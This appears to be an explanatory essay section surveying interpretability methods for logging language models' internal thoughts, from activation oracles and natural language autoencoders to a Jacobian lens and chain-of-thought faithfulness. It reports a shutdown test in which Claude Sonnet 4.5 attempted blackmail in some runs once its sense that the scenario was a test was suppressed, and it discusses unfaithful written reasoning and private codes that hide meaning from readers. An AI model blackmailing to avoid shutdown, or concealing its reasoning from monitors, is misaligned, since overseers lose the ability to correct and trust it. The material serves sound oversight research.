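In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers on more varied tasks, adding yes-or-no classification and predicting text from its surrounding context. Nobody has to write answers for the prediction task, because the text supplies them. They then tested their readers, which they call Activation Oracles, on problems far from the training data. Even readers with narrow training often generalised well, and each added dataset brought further improvement.

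In one test, the researchers trained a target model to play Taboo, a game in which it helps the user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the model's goal and the secret word, "tree", from the model's activations. Such tests are useful because the researchers trained the secret into the model and so know the right answer.

An oracle can name the secret word correctly even if the target model doesn't represent it. Suppose the target model has already hinted that the secret thing has bark and leaves. The oracle could reconstruct those hints from the activations and guess "tree" itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion. It is a serious possibility, given how much of a prompt Nikolaou and colleagues recovered from activations. We could test for it by comparing the oracle with a model that sees only the text. If both do equally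 well, the oracle's answers give no evidence about anything beyond the text.

The reader may also fill gaps with its own knowledge. If researchers have edited a target model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the reader may still answer "Paris" because it learned that in training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested targets and readers with different knowledge and found that the readers could fail to report information that only the target had. Their descriptions often reflected the reader's knowledge more than the target's.

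*Building Better Activation Oracles* also finds faults in the standard training data and in the task of predicting surrounding text. It proposes training on better conversations and on text the target model wrote, using activations from several layers and tokens, and inserting those activations into the reader with a stronger signal. These changes only partly solve the problems. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from a better task that needs no human answers.

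### Turning the description back into a vector

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026. Unlike an oracle, these autoencoders describe an activation vector without being given a question. They work like an SAE, but with an English description instead of a list of latents. One model, the verbaliser, turns the vector into a description, and another, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

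This goal does not require the description to make sense to people, so the two models could develop a private code in which "purple purple seven" stands for a particular vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how the original method discourages this. Both models are first trained on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text, and a penalty during the main training keeps the descriptions close to fluent English.

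A description can also be fluent, lead to a good reconstruction and still include something false. Suppose the reconstructor turns both of these descriptions into the vector (2, 3):

"Greg lives in Italy."

"Greg, a dentist, lives in Italy."

If (2, 3) is the original vector, both descriptions have an error of zero, so the reconstruction score doesn't penalize including "a dentist". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies this problem and argues that larger models won't solve it, because it comes from the training goal. Training the target model to make its vectors easier to reconstruct didn't solve it either, because this removed information that probes could previously read. The paper instead trains the target model together with simple probes for facts whose answers are known independently. This makes those facts easier to check, but someone has to choose them, so the method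 becomes less open-ended.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that, as training continued, descriptions became more useful for predicting the target model's behaviour but also made more claims that the context didn't support. Its remedy, Flow-NLA, predicts how likely different vectors are given the description, instead of predicting a single vector.

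An example with one number shows what this adds. Suppose that one description leaves the activation equally likely to be −1 or 1. Another leaves it at 0 with probability 3/4, and at −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, and the average squared error is also the same:

½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1

¾ × 0 + ⅛ × 4 + ⅛ × 4 = 1

The ordinary method gives both descriptions the same score, while Flow-NLA can distinguish them. In tests on three families of models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but it didn't guarantee that every claim was true.

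*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these descriptions could reveal what further training had changed in a model. The descriptions often revealed the aim of the training before the model had produced any tokens, and the most informative vectors came from positions before the user's prompt. On a test for models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, the method outperformed a baseline that used only the models' outputs, but did worse than the best methods for comparing two models.

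### The words a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a cheaper method that doesn't need a second model. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation vector makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Leaving aside some rescaling, the score for every token in the vocabulary is

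scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

where *h* is the activation vector. *J* is a table of numbers that gives the average effect of a small change in *h* on the last layer's vectors, at the same token and later ones. *W* is the model's own final step, which turns a vector into a score for each token. The researchers averaged the effects over 1,000 texts.

The averaging helps to separate a concept from its use in one sentence. When a model works out how many legs a spider has, the pattern for "spider" makes "8" more likely. In other texts, the same pattern would have different effects, but it would usually make the model more likely to output "spider", so the average identifies the concept as "spider".

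Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and "spider" appeared in the readout although it was in neither the text nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step like this, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time, compared with 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

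As Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21, then 42, then 49 as the calculation passed through the layers. This is close to a log of the steps in a calculation that the model did not write out.

Typically, about 25 of the lens's directions were meaningfully active at once in the middle layers. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about

50,000^25 ÷ (25 × 24 × … × 1) ≈ 2 × 10^92

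possible sets of 25, far too many to list, but recording the set that is active takes only 25 entries.

These 25 words aren't necessarily 25 separate thoughts. After a model had read a few words from a list of 80 animals, the readout included nearly all 80, even those the model had not yet read. The readout seemed to represent the category "animals" through many of its members. When the words in a list were unrelated, the readout included only about six of the words already read at any one time.

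### What lies outside the readout

The verbalizable part, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The rest includes much of the information about grammar and other routine matters. The J-space still had a large effect on what the model reported. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6–7% of the variation, and a part outside it. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. Swapping the part inside the J-space made the new item one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside it.

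The same information can be inside or outside the J-space, depending on the task. In another experiment, the model read a passage with line breaks, and the researchers changed any count in the forties in the J-space to one in the sixties. For one passage, they found:

| Task | Does the count appear in the readout? | Original output | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | No | Breaks the line at about the right place | Same place |
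| Give the length of a line | Yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | F | S |

The model must track line length to continue the passage, but a log based on the lens would omit this and many other routine operations. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token across many layers, the model failed almost completely on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, but it did as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful habit could likewise become so routine that it no longer appears in the readout.

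The lens also can't name some concepts, because each direction corresponds to a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by deriving a direction for each of many longer phrases and ranking the phrases against the activation. The method can recognise a phrase as a unit only if the phrase is among the candidates.

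A larger vocabulary wouldn't solve the problem of *kill* and *humans*. Gurnee and colleagues describe the readout as a bag of concepts, in which "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all be present without any sign of how they are related. Attitudes are also hard to read off, as one of their experiments shows. They told the model to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated concept. The concept appeared in the readout in nearly every trial under both instructions.

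When the model was told not to think about the concept, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. Neither appeared when it was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure, but the words might be a response to the instruction itself.

Even such an incomplete log can reveal thoughts that affect a model's behaviour. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the readout included words such as "leverage", "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model's recognition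 that the scenario was artificial had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs without that recognition.

### Thoughts that the model writes down

A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before answering, is already something like a thought log. It needs no decoding, and it can express whole propositions, goals and degrees of confidence. The model can also use it to work out the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing J-space directions harmed Claude's performance on mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them all internally.

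But the written reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models gave false reasons for their answers. He also expects chains of thought to leave out important attitudes. An activation log could help to check the written reasoning, since a concept that affects the answer but never appears there would suggest an omission.

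### Whether there is one correct log

All these methods assume that there is a correct sequence of attitudes to log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a conference talk, uses Davidson's point about incompatible sets of beliefs to object to thought logging. If several interpretations satisfy every constraint, there may be no unique sequence to recover, and the log will depend on its designers' choices.

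Chess gives a simple example. Suppose a program chooses moves by multiplying its confidence that a move will win by the value it places on winning, and that losing has a value of zero. Two logs could explain why it moves its queen to f8:

80% confident, winning worth 1: 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

40% confident, winning worth 2: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

If the second log also halves the program's confidence for every other move, we would predict exactly the same moves from either log. We would also predict the same decisions about when to accept a draw, as long as a draw has the same value in both. We therefore can't find out which log is correct by watching more games.

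One reply is to look inside the program. Davidson worked only from behaviour, but Lewis allowed all the physical facts about Karl. Chalmers would use a network's activations, weights and history, and relevant facts about its environment. If a number inside the program matches how often it wins from similar positions, and the program uses that number to report its chances, we have good reason to prefer the first log.

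This reply works only if the network has separate states for confidence and value. It might store only their product, 0.8, and then nothing inside it would make one log more accurate than the other. In that case, the log could use Chalmers's generalised attitudes, which don't have to match ordinary beliefs and desires. It could record "expected value of moving to f8: 0.8" and leave out the two factors.

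The abstract suggests adding stricter constraints, such as ideal rationality, or giving up the view that attitudes are whatever the best interpretation says they are. Assuming ideal rationality would rule out many interpretations, but it would fit existing language models poorly. Chalmers notes that they may answer the same question differently depending on how it is asked, which he compares to a person only partly believing something. For such a model, the correct description may be "judges that *p* when the question takes this form" rather than "believes *p*".

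We could also accept several logs and rely on what they share. In both chess logs, the program is trying to win and expects the queen move to help, so we can record that without choosing between them. It would be a serious problem if two equally good logs differed on whether a system expects a war or wants one, because a safety researcher would need to know which.
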